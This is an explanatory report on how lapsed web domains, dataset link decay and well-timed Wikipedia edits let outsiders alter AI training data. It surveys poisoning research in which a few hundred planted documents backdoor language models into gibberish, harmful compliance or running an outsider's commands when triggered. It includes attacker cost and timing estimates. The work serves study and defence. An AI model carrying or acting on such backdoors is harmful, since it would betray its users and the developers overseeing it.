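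Lever, Walls and colleagues (2016) introduced the term "residual trust" in *Domain-Z*. They found 27,758 domains that were blacklisted publicly after expiring and changing owner, or 8.7% of all the names listed since 2009. Among domains that malware had contacted, the figure was 238,279, or 3.9%. These percentages can't be compared with EchoLoc's because they are the share of harmful domains that had a previous owner, while EchoLoc estimates the share of second-hand domains that are harmful.

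A domain can carry residual trust even if people don't visit a website on it. One of Lever's cases concerns Benedictine University, whose DNS records listed several servers to direct its web and email traffic. Two of them were on a domain that belonged to another organisation, which let it expire. The resulting outage should have alerted the university, but it went unnoticed because the other servers kept working. A search-marketing company then bought the domain and answered every request with the address of an advertising site. Some of the university's traffic went to that site, depending on which server answered.

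*Domains Do Change Their Spots* (So, Miramirkhani and colleagues, 2022) examines who still contacts lapsed domains and why. The researchers looked for names that had more than a million recorded DNS lookups before expiry and that drop-catch services had not registered. They bought 201 domains for $1,464.64, about $7 each, and gave each one a server that answered every web request with an error page and logged the visitor. Between August and December 2019, these servers recorded about 651 million requests from 5.5 million IP addresses.

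Much of that traffic had nothing to do with the domains, since automated scanners probe any server they can find. The team therefore ran 52 identical servers without domain names and classed as bots all visitors to those servers, as well as any that triggered hidden traps or appeared on blocklists. It counted requests for pages that had existed on the old site as a sign of residual trust. By these tests, about half of the IP addresses making web requests belonged to visitors still looking for the old service.

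Nearly all visitors with residual trust went to a handful of domains. On 93% of the domains, they made up no more than 1% of the IP addresses. A single former torrent tracker, which had helped file-sharers find one another, received roughly three quarters of these visitors. The researchers had chosen names with heavy traffic, whereas in a pilot test, ten lapsed domains with little past traffic received no more requests than servers without a domain name. A typical lapsed domain therefore brings its buyer almost no visitors, but a buyer who can afford a few hundred names has a fair chance of getting one that brings many.

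Automated traffic to a lapsed domain lasts longer than human traffic. Traffic to a former sports news site faded within a month. Requests from apps that used an old Android library, and from software that tracked the use of university computer labs, held steady throughout the study because nobody had updated the programs. A script that downloads images for a training dataset from an old list of addresses also sends this kind of automated request.

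### Sites revived under their old names

Most of the new owners in the EchoLoc examples don't try to resemble the old one. A site about books on clothing became a directory of betting services for Vietnam, and the official site of an academic conference now hosts gambling. The buyer gets the old site's incoming links and its standing with search engines and security filters, which may rate a ten-year-old name above a new one. Infoblox describes a criminal group, Sable Squirrel, that uses lapsed domains for this inherited legitimacy and registers new lookalike names to promote its streaming brands. The group controls more than 10,000 domains, and TechRadar's *Even dead websites aren't safe* gives an extrapolated estimate of over $7 million for its spending on expired names.

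In a revival, the new owner publishes something that could pass for the old site. The Hairpin, an American women's website, stopped publishing in 2018. In January 2024, Wired reported that a new owner had filled its old address with AI-generated articles to attract search traffic. Some of the original articles were still there, but with men's names in place of those of the women who wrote them. A reader who followed an old link could therefore find the original article credited to someone who didn't write it.

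The Unofficial Apple Weblog, or TUAW, closed in 2015 and reappeared in 2024 with AI-generated text under the names of its former writers, some of whom objected publicly. The new owner had the domain but not the old articles, and said it had rewritten them from copies in the Internet Archive. Readers had trusted the site partly because of its writers, and the sale of the domain could not transfer that trust.

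According to the revived TUAW site, its new owner bought the domain from Yahoo, so the name never lapsed. A sale like that leaves the creation date unchanged, and neither EchoLoc nor Infoblox's daily count would include it. Even when a domain does lapse, EchoLoc may miss a good imitation of the old site, because it classifies a site by its current content and treats blogs as low-risk. It could easily classify a revived blog with invented authors as benign.

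## Audits of training datasets

The risk lapsed domains pose to an image dataset depends on how many of its listed images are on domains that anyone can buy, and whether people still download those images. Carlini and colleagues measured both for ten image lists, mostly in 2022. They also studied how easily a short-lived edit could get into Wikipedia's dumps. Later audits have counted how many images on such lists can still be downloaded, and how many known errors remain in stored copies.

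### What it costs to control part of a list

Carlini and colleagues used two data centres to look up every domain in each list, in May 2022 and again in August. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups found no record of it, so a short outage wouldn't make a domain count as expired. They treated an expired domain as buyable if registrars offered it that August, but left out names that speculators already held, because buying from them is often slow and expensive.

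| Dataset | Released | Images listed | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% |

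PubFig and FaceScrub are lists of celebrity photographs, and the others pair images with captions from web pages. Older lists tend to have a higher share of images on expired domains, but age doesn't fully explain the differences. COYO-700M was brand new and still had a higher share than Conceptual Captions, which was four years old. The lists also vary greatly in size, so PubFig's 6.48% is fewer than 4,000 images, while LAION-400M's 0.71% is about 2.9 million.

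An attacker would start with the domains that offer the most images per dollar. At Google Domains' July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,800 images at roughly 0.15 cents each. Carlini and colleagues use 0.01% as their benchmark because earlier poisoning experiments had often needed no more than that. Lapsed domains cost So and colleagues about $7 each. At that price, $60 buys eight domains, and each would have to host some 5,000 of the images. Further images cost more because the remaining domains host fewer of them per dollar. For $1,000, the attacker would get at least 204,000 images, at up to half a cent each.

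Downloading a dataset's images as soon as its list of URLs comes out doesn't remove the risk. Carlini and colleagues checked COYO-700M on the day it was released, 30 August 2022, and found that 0.1% of its images, or about 750,000, were on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for less than $1,000. The compilers had spent nearly a year collecting the list, so domains from the first months had time to expire before the release.

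### Who still downloads the images

The new owner of a lapsed domain can reach a dataset's users only if some of them still download the images instead of using copies made years ago. To test whether anyone does, Carlini and colleagues bought six lapsed domains from each dataset's list: the three that hosted the most images and three chosen at random. From August 2022, their server answered every image request with a 404 error and logged the time, the requested address and a hashed form of the visitor's IP address. It received about 15 million requests a month, many of them from crawlers and other visitors unrelated to the datasets.

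A visitor counted as a dataset user if it passed two tests. It had to request at least 90% of the dataset's URLs on the six purchased domains, including at least one on each domain. At least half of its requests to those domains also had to be for URLs in the dataset. For Conceptual Captions 3M, only 64 of the 2,401 IP addresses that requested images in a month passed both tests.

The order of the requests is even better evidence that visitors had the list. Each list's addresses are in random order, and most visitors who downloaded Conceptual 12M, a larger relative of the 3M list, requested them in exactly that order, which would be hard to do without the list. About 77% of the traffic also carried the default browser signature of img2dataset, the most popular download tool.

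Carlini and colleagues counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, although they give the period as six months in one place and twelve in another. The true number was probably higher, because their tests miss anyone who spread a download over several IP addresses or used only part of a list. Missing partial use matters most for the billion-image LAION lists, which people seldom download whole and mainly use as a source for smaller datasets. However, nobody knows how many of the counted downloads were used to train a model.

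Download counts from dataset platforms are much larger. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) reports 2.2 million downloads of the DataComp datasets from the hosting platform Hugging Face. These are downloads of the table of image addresses and captions, so the count may include people who never fetched the images.

### The search for a real takeover

Carlini and colleagues also checked whether anyone had already carried out such an attack. They looked for domains whose owner and images had both changed since a dataset's release.

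For Conceptual Captions 3M, the original images were available for comparison. Among domains with more than ten images, the comparison revealed one with a new owner and visibly different pictures. It belonged to a speculator who answered every image request with an advertisement. An exact comparison of the files turned up two more candidates, but both still belonged to their original owners, who had let the DNS records lapse for a while and re-encoded the images.

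LAION-400M was harder to audit because nobody had kept the original files. Carlini and colleagues instead used the surviving CLIP embeddings, lists of numbers that the image model CLIP computes so that similar pictures get similar numbers. They compared the embeddings from November 2021 with those of their own downloads, and counted an image as modified if the similarity was below 0.99, where 1 is identical. By this measure, 175 million images had changed by April 2022, and 183 million by August. These images came from more than four million of the list's 5.6 million domains.

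Most of the 175 million apparent changes in the first five months probably reflect a one-off difference, such as the way the two groups' software resized or compressed the same pictures. If that many images had really changed, the next four months should have added far more than eight million. The 45% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of how many of the web's pictures changed in nine months.

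The researchers then examined a few thousand of the affected domains, including the 700 with the most modified images, and found none that looked malicious. Many still belonged to their original owners, and others were for sale.

This is decent evidence against a large, crude attack, since a buyer who wanted many images cheaply would choose the kind of domain that the 700 were meant to catch. It is weak evidence about small ones. Suppose that 100 of the four million domains had been malicious. A random sample of 3,000 would have included even one of them only about 7% of the time. An attacker could also have:

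- made changes too slight to push the similarity below 0.99
- bought the domain at auction, which keeps its old creation date
- sent the altered picture only to visitors that looked like dataset downloaders
- used an ordinary photograph that looks harmless to anyone who inspects it.

The search covered two datasets and its LAION part ended in August 2022, so it can't rule out anything since.

### What later downloads recovered

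Carlini and colleagues measured the exposure of these lists in 2022, and the lists have changed since then. In December 2023 the association LAION withdrew LAION-5B, the parent of its billion-image lists, after a researcher found child sexual abuse material among the linked images. It released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. According to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (Merchant, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and colleagues, 2025), LAION removed 2,236 links that matched databases of known illegal content. The new list has about 5.5 billion entries, compared with 5.85 billion in the old one, so the two must differ in other ways as well. The new list remains in use, and Merchant and colleagues selected 19 million images from it for their training set. LAION and other maintainers have also added hashes to several lists.

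Audits after 2022 have mostly counted failed downloads rather than domains available to buy. The best-documented case is CommonPool, a list of 12.8 billion image addresses from the DataComp project. Its compilers downloaded every image before they released the list in April 2023, so every address worked at the start. Hong and colleagues tried to download a random sample of 12.8 million entries in April 2025, and 21.4% failed. About 1.5 million of the 2.7 million failures involved websites that were no longer available. In 19% of the failures, the site refused access, so the image may still have been there.

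Two other teams recovered similar shares. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025), a study of how websites signal whether AI developers may use their content, lists 98.3 million of 128 million CommonPool images as accessible, or 77%. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) describes a crawl of 371.8 million DataComp addresses in April 2026, of which 76.1% returned a file. Only 39.6% gave a usable image, mainly because a rule rejected small pictures. At the loss rate Hong and colleagues observed, about 11% a year, only 70% would have been left by then. Losses may have slowed, as they often do once the short-lived addresses have gone, or the crawled part of the list may have been more durable. None of these figures show whether the returned files were the originals.

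Lists of links to text documents can decay much further. In *RefinedGAW*, Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues (2026) describe a dataset of 122 million documents from 26 crawls of German academic websites between 2012 and 2025. They published an index of addresses and descriptions, with a tool for downloading the documents again. Only 36% of the web-page records and 40% of the PDF records still downloaded. The share that downloaded was 19% for the 2013 crawl and 75% for the 2025 crawl. Of the PDFs that downloaded, 56% were byte-for-byte identical to the original file.

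These losses probably provide almost no evidence about domains for sale, since the crawls started from about 150 domains of German universities and similar institutions, which rarely lapse. In 2022, a buyer of expired domains could have taken control of far more content in LAION-400M than in these crawls, although less than 1% of that dataset was on such domains.

Users of a web snapshot still depend on live addresses if the snapshot did not keep the kind of file they want. *WordScape* (2023) describes a project that took links to word-processor documents from Common Crawl and downloaded them from the live web. For the March 2023 release, 41% of the addresses failed or returned something unusable, compared with 67% for a release from late 2021. Error codes such as 404 accounted for 20% of all addresses checked for the March 2023 release and 27% for the older one. The remaining failures included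 endless redirects and files that weren't safe to open.

### Editing Wikipedia just before the copy

Wikipedia asks developers to use its dumps instead of crawling the live site. Editors undo most vandalism within minutes, so an attacker who wants a bad edit in a dump has to make it shortly before the dump copies the page. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning. They estimated how often it would work but made no edits themselves.

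The timing of Wikipedia's dumps was predictable. In 2022 the English Wikipedia dump started on the 1st and 20th of each month and took nearly a day. Several programs ran in parallel, each copying its own block of articles in order of ID number. Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, published the start times, and the pace hardly varied between dumps, so if one dump reached an article five hours and ten minutes after it began, the next would take about as long to reach it.

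Dumps don't record when each article was copied, but the time can be estimated from the public edit history. An article was copied between the last edit that the dump includes and the first that it leaves out. Those two edits may be days apart, but articles are copied in sequence, so edits to the articles just before and after it narrow the range. The resulting estimates were off by at most 27 minutes on average, and most predictions for the next dump were within half an hour.

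To see how long bad edits last, the researchers searched the comments on all edits from January 2021 to June 2022 for words that editors use when they undo something. They assumed that each matching edit undid the one before it. About 35% of the reversions took more than 30 minutes, and 32% took more than an hour.

An attacker has to balance two risks, since an early edit may be undone before the dump arrives and a late one may miss it. If the attacker shifts every edit by an amount *a* from the predicted time, the share that gets into the dump is at least

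A(a) = (1/N) × Σ (1 − r_i) × s_i

where N is the number of articles and the sum runs over all of them. Here r_i is the chance that editors undo the edit to article i before the dump copies it. The value s_i is 1 if the edit comes before the earliest time at which the dump could have reached the article, and 0 otherwise. The best choice of *a* gave 0.065, or 6.5% of articles.

That number is better understood as the chance that one well-timed edit to an average article survives into the dump. It doesn't mean that someone could rewrite a fifteenth of Wikipedia, because rate limits and bans would stop an account that tried. For a single article, the number may be too low, because the formula counts every doubtful case as a failure and allows only one attempt. But the method can't separate vandalism from honest mistakes that editors undid, and editors may react faster to one than to the other.

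Smaller Wikipedias were often more exposed. Of the 35 other languages that Carlini and colleagues examined, 22 had a higher rate than English. The rates ran from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. A smaller encyclopedia takes less time to copy and changes less between dumps, so the timing is easier to predict.

Wikipedia's share of training data has varied widely. It supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an influential language model from 2018. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wikipedia accounts for 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open training corpus. Altering 6.5% of Wikipedia's articles would affect about 0.004% of the documents in such a corpus, though developers may give Wikipedia more weight than its size suggests.

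### Lapsed domains in crawled text

Most training text comes from broad crawls, where the share of pages from re-registered domains is much harder to measure. A researcher would need the ownership history of millions of domains up to the time the crawler visited each one. If a new owner put up a page before the crawl, the dataset contains only that page, with no earlier version to compare it with.

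*Privacy Policies over Time* (2020) gives some idea of how many lapsed domains a web dataset can contain. It describes about a million privacy policies from web archives, covering more than twenty years. Many of the sites had lapsed during that time and ended up with parking services, which fill unused domains with advertisements. The policy of GoDaddy, which also parks domains, had replaced the original on 7,092 domains, and that of HugeDomains, a domain reseller, on another 2,275. The compilers removed these domains before their analysis, which left 108,499 sites. The domains removed for these two companies equaled almost 9% of the number that remained. The share in training corpora may well be smaller, since crawls cover a shorter period and many parked pages have little text.

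Developers filter crawled text before training, which must remove much of the residue. Graf and colleagues ran pages with public comments through the Dolma 3 filters to measure how often text from outsiders would survive. Of the pages whose comments appeared in the extracted text, about 5.5% passed every filter. Apart from a blocklist of addresses, the filters check only the text itself, for length, repetition, language and apparent quality. They would probably catch a parking page with a few lines of boilerplate. A revived blog with fluent articles under stolen names is more likely to pass, because nothing in its text shows that the domain has a new owner.

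### Errors that outlive their correction

Even without an attacker or a change of domain owner, a dataset keeps any mistake that a publisher corrects after the crawl. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) measures how common this is for texts with publicly recorded errors, using the European Union's official corrigenda to its laws, verified errata to internet technical standards, and a database of retracted scientific papers.

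| Corrections | Dataset searched | Errors still present |
|---|---|---|
| EU law | EurlexResources, a collection of legal texts | 1,989 of 2,082 (95.5%) |
| EU law | FineWeb-2, Italian and French web pages | at least 124 of 1,764 (7.0%) |
| Internet standards | A sample of FineWeb, English web pages | at least 60 of 2,321 (2.6%) |
| Retracted papers | peS2o, a collection of scientific papers | about 12,200 of 38,422 (32%) |

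Because of one error, the French text of an EU directive required employers to keep certain records for at least one year instead of two. In a random sample of 100 errors from the legal collection, 46 changed the meaning, a figure, a cross-reference, the responsible authority or the scope of a rule. Scope is the most debatable category, and without it the number falls to 20. The scientific collection contained no mention of the retraction for 79% of the retracted papers.

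The 95.5% is unsurprising because EurlexResources contains laws as first published, errors included, and Gracia found no corrigenda in the files checked. The web figures are minimums, because Gracia read only a few candidate pages for each correction. The result for internet standards depends heavily on which date is used. It counts pages crawled more than a month after someone reported the error. When Gracia used the date of the erratum's last update instead, only two of the 60 cases remained, mostly because an administrative change in 2019 had updated many of the entries.

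Downloading the pages again would not have fixed the legal errors, because the EU publishes a corrigendum as a separate document and leaves the original text unchanged. The original link still works and leads to the same mistake. A dataset would need to link each text to its correction, as Gracia recommends.

Gracia also tested whether models repeat the errors. Without access to any documents, five models answered 59 questions whose correct answer depended on a correction. Of the 295 answers, 57% gave neither the wrong version nor the corrected one. Of the rest, 45% gave the wrong one (margin of error 31% to 60%), about what guessing would produce. When the models saw both versions side by side, they chose the corrected one in 53% of cases. With dates and the word "corrigendum" attached, the four larger models chose it almost every time.

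However, the study does not connect those answers to the datasets. A model trained on a legal collection that includes EurlexResources did not favour the wrong versions more than the general model it was based on, although Gracia had predicted that it would.

Gracia wrote down the plan for each step before running it and timestamped a fingerprint of it in the Bitcoin blockchain. For three steps the timestamp came 5 to 22 minutes after the first results, so the only evidence that those plans came first is Gracia's own logs. Six quality checks failed, including the first one for the 95.5% figure. Gracia then changed the search rule, and a new sample passed. A larger weakness is that a single AI model, Claude, did nearly all the reading and classifying, and a law student reviewed only the legal examples and a few other passages. Gracia declares a commercial interest as co-founder of Loxyn, which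 develops the study's measuring tool, sells knowledge tools to businesses and has applied for patents. Gracia funded the work privately and published the data, so others can check it.

### Same name, different data

Researchers compare models by training them on the same dataset, but teams that download a dataset from a list of URLs at different times can get different files. Carlini and colleagues compared a 2018 copy of Conceptual Captions 3M with what they downloaded from the same URLs in 2023. Of the 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million, a third of the original set, were byte-for-byte identical. Many of the changed files were probably the same pictures in a new size or format.

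Downloads from a single year can differ too. *DialogCC* (2022), which presents a collection of conversations with pictures, reports that a March 2023 download of the same list yielded 2.78 million training images, roughly 100,000 fewer than Carlini and colleagues found online that year. *Caption Supervision Enables Robust Learners* (Feuer, Joshi and Hegde, 2022) reports obtaining 9.7 million pairs from a list of about 12 million, and notes that because links fail, every group gets its own version of a dataset. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (Cooper, 2024) argues for the same reason that LAION is not a stable benchmark.

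Kinetics-400 is a set of more than 300,000 short clips of human actions, published as YouTube links. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Video Action Recognition* (2020) reports that only about 280,000 clips could still be downloaded by 2020, a loss of 5% a year, and that fair comparison between methods is impossible. *AViD Dataset* (2020) reports a somewhat higher total loss of over 10% since release. The clips became unavailable because users deleted their videos or made them private, even though YouTube still owns the domain.

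Replacing the missing items restores a dataset's size but not its original content. *A Short Note on the Kinetics-700-2020 Human Action Dataset* (2020) describes a renamed version of Kinetics-700 with new clips in place of the missing ones. Other teams replace missing items as they download. For *Theia*, Giano, Severini and colleagues (2026) wanted 100,000 pictures from Incidents1M, a list of disaster photographs. Whenever a link failed for good, their program took another from the 1.7 million that remained. They got exactly 100,000 images, but a team that ran the same program a year later would get a different set. The missing pictures may also not be a random selection, if news photographs disappear faster than pictures on other kinds of site.

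Some dataset builders now report how much of their data is still available or store the files themselves. *CineMME* (2026), a test of video understanding, comes with a July 2026 audit that found 50 of its 975 source videos unavailable. Without those videos, 1,575 of its 1,600 multiple-choice questions remain, and later users at least know which questions to leave out. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) archives its images because links would need constant monitoring. When an image has to be removed, it is replaced with a similar one from a reserve of about 25 million, so researchers need to record which version of the dataset they used.

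### What a recorded address can't prove

Provenance records often consist of little more than a web address. Suppose a list contains the address of a ferry company's photograph of a red ferry, and an image generator trained from that list produces a suspiciously similar ferry. The address alone doesn't show that the model was trained on the photograph. By the time the developer tried to download it, the company may have replaced it with a picture of a white boat, a new owner of the domain may have put an advertisement there, or the link may have stopped working.

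A web address is also poor evidence of who made something. Of the 124 errors in EU law that Gracia found on the web, 113 were on sites that don't belong to the EU. A record of those addresses would identify the sites that copied the law, not the institution that wrote it. Hong and colleagues distinguish the person in a photograph from the copyright holder, the uploader and the host of the site. The address identifies at most the host, and it may identify the wrong host if the address has changed owners.

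The terms of use can also change between the collection of an image's address and the download of the image. CommonPool's addresses come from crawls between 2014 and 2022. Since 2023 many sites have changed their robots.txt files, which tell crawlers where they may go, to keep AI developers out. Common Crawl respects those files, but Hong and colleagues report that the tool for downloading CommonPool's images didn't check the current versions, although it obeyed restrictions attached to individual images. Pictures from a site whose owner objected in 2024 could therefore still be downloaded in 2025 under a permission from 2018. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* holds whoever downloads the images responsible for following a site's current terms.

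CommonPool's open licence covers its table of image addresses but not the images. Keeping the two separate also makes it easy for dataset makers to pass responsibility to the websites that host the images. When a person found their own medical records through LAION-5B and asked for their removal, a member of the LAION team replied that this was up to the website, because LAION didn't host the images.

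A better record would include the time of capture and a fingerprint of the content. Idahl and colleagues include both in their index of the German academic pages, along with links between different texts that appeared at the same address. Someone with a copy of a page can then check whether it matches the one in the dataset. But the index can't restore a text that has disappeared from the web, and most of the recorded pages can no longer be downloaded.

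The gap between list and training data also affects research on membership inference attacks, which try to tell from a model's behaviour whether it trained on a given item. Such attacks could help an artist prove unauthorised use, but testing them requires some images that were definitely in the training data. In *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models*, Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues (2023) took theirs from the LAION list used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. About 10% of the links were dead by then, and some might already have failed when Stable Diffusion's developers downloaded the images, so Dubiński and colleagues could not guarantee that any particular picture on the list was in the training set.

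## Controlled experiments on altered pages

The audits measure how much of a dataset a domain buyer could change, but a few bad examples might not affect a model trained on hundreds of millions. To test this, researchers alter part of the data, train a model on it and compare it with a model trained on the unaltered data. Others put false documents into a collection that a model searches before it answers. In both kinds of experiment, small amounts of altered content have changed models' behaviour, although most of the behaviours tested were simple.

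### A thousand replaced images

Carlini and colleagues ran the experiment closest to a domain takeover. Earlier poisoning experiments on models that link images and text had used about three million images and let the attacker rewrite the captions too. Someone who buys a lapsed domain on the LAION-400M list can't change the captions, and the dataset is over a hundred times larger. The researchers therefore searched the list for images that already had suitable captions and were on domains that a buyer could get for $1,000 in total. They replaced those images in their own copy of the dataset and trained a model on it with OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP.

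A model trained on captioned pictures learns which pictures go with which words. If many captions that mention ferries are paired with pictures of one particular lighthouse, the model can learn to label that lighthouse a ferry, even if no one has changed the captions.

Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, to try to give targeted images a wrong label from one of ten categories. This worked in 60% of trials. When they replaced 1,000 images to make Stable Diffusion's safety filter flag a targeted image as unsafe, they succeeded in over 90% of trials.

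The attack needed fewer than one in 200 of the images that $1,000 would have bought. But those images needed the right captions, which limits the mistakes an attacker could cause. The researchers also trained on only one size of dataset, so their result doesn't show whether 1,000 images would be enough in LAION-2B-en, which is more than five times as large.

### 250 documents at every size tested

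Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether more clean text dilutes the effect of poisoned documents. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Larger models usually get more training text. In the main runs, each model got about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set.

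The attack used the documents to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Here the model was supposed to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured the effect by perplexity, which rises as text becomes harder to predict, and took an increase of 50 as a sign of noticeable damage. The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100.

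They then varied the share of poisoned examples directly, from 0.1% to 5% of the data, while teaching a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, and hardly on their share of the data. They found the same in fine-tuning, a later stage of training on a smaller set of examples. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests.

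Later studies partly support this. *TARE* (2026), a study of backdoor defences, reports that the effect levelled off at 250 documents in a model with 410 million parameters, and 1,000 documents worked no better. Fifty documents worked 60% to 79% of the time by the loosest criterion. The test used only one model size, so it supports the figure of 250 but does not show that the figure stays the same as models grow.

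*PoisonForge* (2026) describes fine-tuning tests on 12 models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. Ten poisoned examples, 1% of the training set, produced an average attack success rate of 38.8%. For 11 of the models, at least one version of the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time. Larger models were not consistently more or less vulnerable than smaller ones.

### What a few captured domains are worth

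The share of training text that an attacker controls is

p = n × L / T

where n is the number of poisoned documents, L their average length in tokens and T the total number of training tokens. Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The table compares that fixed number with a fixed share of 0.001%. Its last row is a hypothetical training set, about 40 times larger than any they tested.

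| Training text | 250 documents as a share | Documents needed for 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (smallest model) | 0.0035% | about 70 |
| 260 billion tokens (largest model) | 0.00016% | about 1,550 |
| 10 trillion tokens (hypothetical) | 0.000004% | about 60,000 |

If an attack needs a fixed share of the data, a captured domain becomes less useful to an attacker as training sets grow, because few sites have tens of thousands of pages in a crawl. The domain stays useful if the attack needs only a fixed number of documents, and may become more useful because a larger crawl is more likely to include it. A defunct club's website with a few hundred pages could then be enough, even though lapsed domains host less than 1% of a dataset.

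Percentages still matter for changes that nobody has planned. Parking notices and outdated timetables don't all teach the same lesson, so their main effect would be on a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share ε of the training text and measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text:

Δ(ε) = P_poisoned(ε) / P_clean − 1 ≈ C × ε^a

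Here C and a are constants fitted to the results, which change with model size and training time. If a were 1.5, for example, a tenth of the corruption would do about a thirtieth of the damage. By this measure, 250 parking notices among billions of pages would have a negligible effect, though 250 documents that share a trigger might have a larger one.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data to a fine-tuning set can make poisoned examples more effective. They fine-tuned a model on 600 examples in which a user called Michael asked for the name of a bird and got an obsolete name from a 19th-century book. When Michael later asked about other subjects, the model replied like someone from the 19th century only 8% of the time. When the researchers added 20,000 clean examples, in which other users asked for bird names and got ones still in use,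 the rate rose to 72% for Michael and stayed low for other users.

They suggest that the original examples left it unclear whether the bird question or the name Michael caused the old-fashioned answers, and that the clean examples ruled out the bird question. The effect needs both a minimum number of poisoned examples and clean data that resembles them. With 100 poisoned examples instead of 600, the rate in a second model was about 8% instead of 77%.

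### Whether the effect survives later training

After pretraining a language model on web text, developers train it on curated conversations and on preferences between possible answers before releasing it. This later training might erase what a few bad documents taught the model. Souly and colleagues did not test their models after this kind of training, but they found that continued training on clean web text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

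Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested four behaviours in models with up to 7 billion parameters. They poisoned 0.1% of 100 billion training tokens and then put the models through both later stages. Three of the behaviours needed a trigger:

- writing gibberish
- repeating the text of the prompt, which could reveal private instructions
- complying with harmful requests.

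The fourth, a preference for one product or a belief in a false fact, needed none and could affect anyone who asked about the subject.

Gibberish, prompt repetition and false beliefs all survived. The backdoor for harmful requests did not, although the trigger still made the model's answers incoherent. Gibberish survived even when only 0.001% of the training text was poisoned.

The false beliefs are closest to what the owner of a revived website might want to spread. But Zhang and colleagues tested them only at 0.1%, or 100 million tokens. That is about 60,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used, which is more than a few captured domains would usually supply.

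Graf and colleagues tested smaller amounts of poisoned data, trying to instil preferences such as Boeing over Airbus. At a poisoned share of 0.001%, their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, was trained on roughly half a million poisoned tokens, close to the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. It chose the favoured company in 63.7% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. After fine-tuning on clean conversations, the gap shrank from 11 points to about 2. Fine-tuning removed more of the effect in larger models. At a poisoned share of 0.1%, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the largest under 15%.

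Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite trend for a different behaviour. Their models are agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer, and the poisoned text taught them to run an outsider's command when they met a trigger. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, then trained the models on clean data in three further stages. They counted a prompt as a success if the model ran the command in at least one of 32 attempts.

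When the trigger was ordinary text in the user's request, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts with the 4-billion-parameter model and 13.1% with the 0.6-billion-parameter model. When the trigger was a rare string in other text given to the agent, the rates were 10.5% and 2.1%. All three model sizes tested were trained on the same amount of poisoned text, so greater exposure to it does not explain why the larger models were more vulnerable.

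After a single training run with the rare string and 2,500 poisoned documents, the large model ran the command on 1.4% of prompts. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to produce gibberish, and the effect was far stronger. Their figure therefore can't serve as a general threshold. The number of documents required might stay constant for one behaviour as training sets grow, yet differ greatly between behaviours.

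### From a web page to the training text

Souly, Zhang, Hu and their colleagues put their documents directly into the training text, but a real web page first has to get through text extraction and filtering.

Graf and colleagues estimated the chance that a comment on someone else's website reaches the training text. They multiplied the share of crawled pages that had comments (about 3.4%), the share of planted comments that appeared in the extracted text (71.9%), and their survival rate in filtering (5.5%). The result is 0.13%, so someone would have to target roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the training set.

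The owner of a domain can add text to its pages without using a comment form. At the same extraction and filtering rates, about 6,300 crawled pages would yield 250 documents. This is only a rough guide, because the owner can write the whole page, while most of the text on a page with comments belongs to somebody else. Deduplication, which removes repeated documents, made no difference in Graf and colleagues' test, but it would presumably remove more if a new owner put the same page at hundreds of old addresses.

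Much of what appears on lapsed domains would never reach the training text. Graf and colleagues found that advertisements served by automated ad networks don't reach it, because Common Crawl saves pages without running the scripts that load the ads. A parked domain that shows only such advertisements would contribute almost nothing.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite crawled text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the signal of gibberish attacks but preserved about two thirds of the planted claims. The gibberish attack behind the figure of 250 is therefore one of the easier ones to remove, while false statements in fluent prose are harder to catch.

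Commercial training differs from these experiments in other ways too. Graf and colleagues used the filters of one open project, and other developers' filters may keep more or fewer of the same pages. Hu and colleagues note that many developers now add a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that gives extra weight to high-quality text. Nobody knows whether poisoned documents have more or less effect after that stage. The 13-billion-parameter model that Souly and colleagues used is also small by commercial standards.

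### False documents in retrieval

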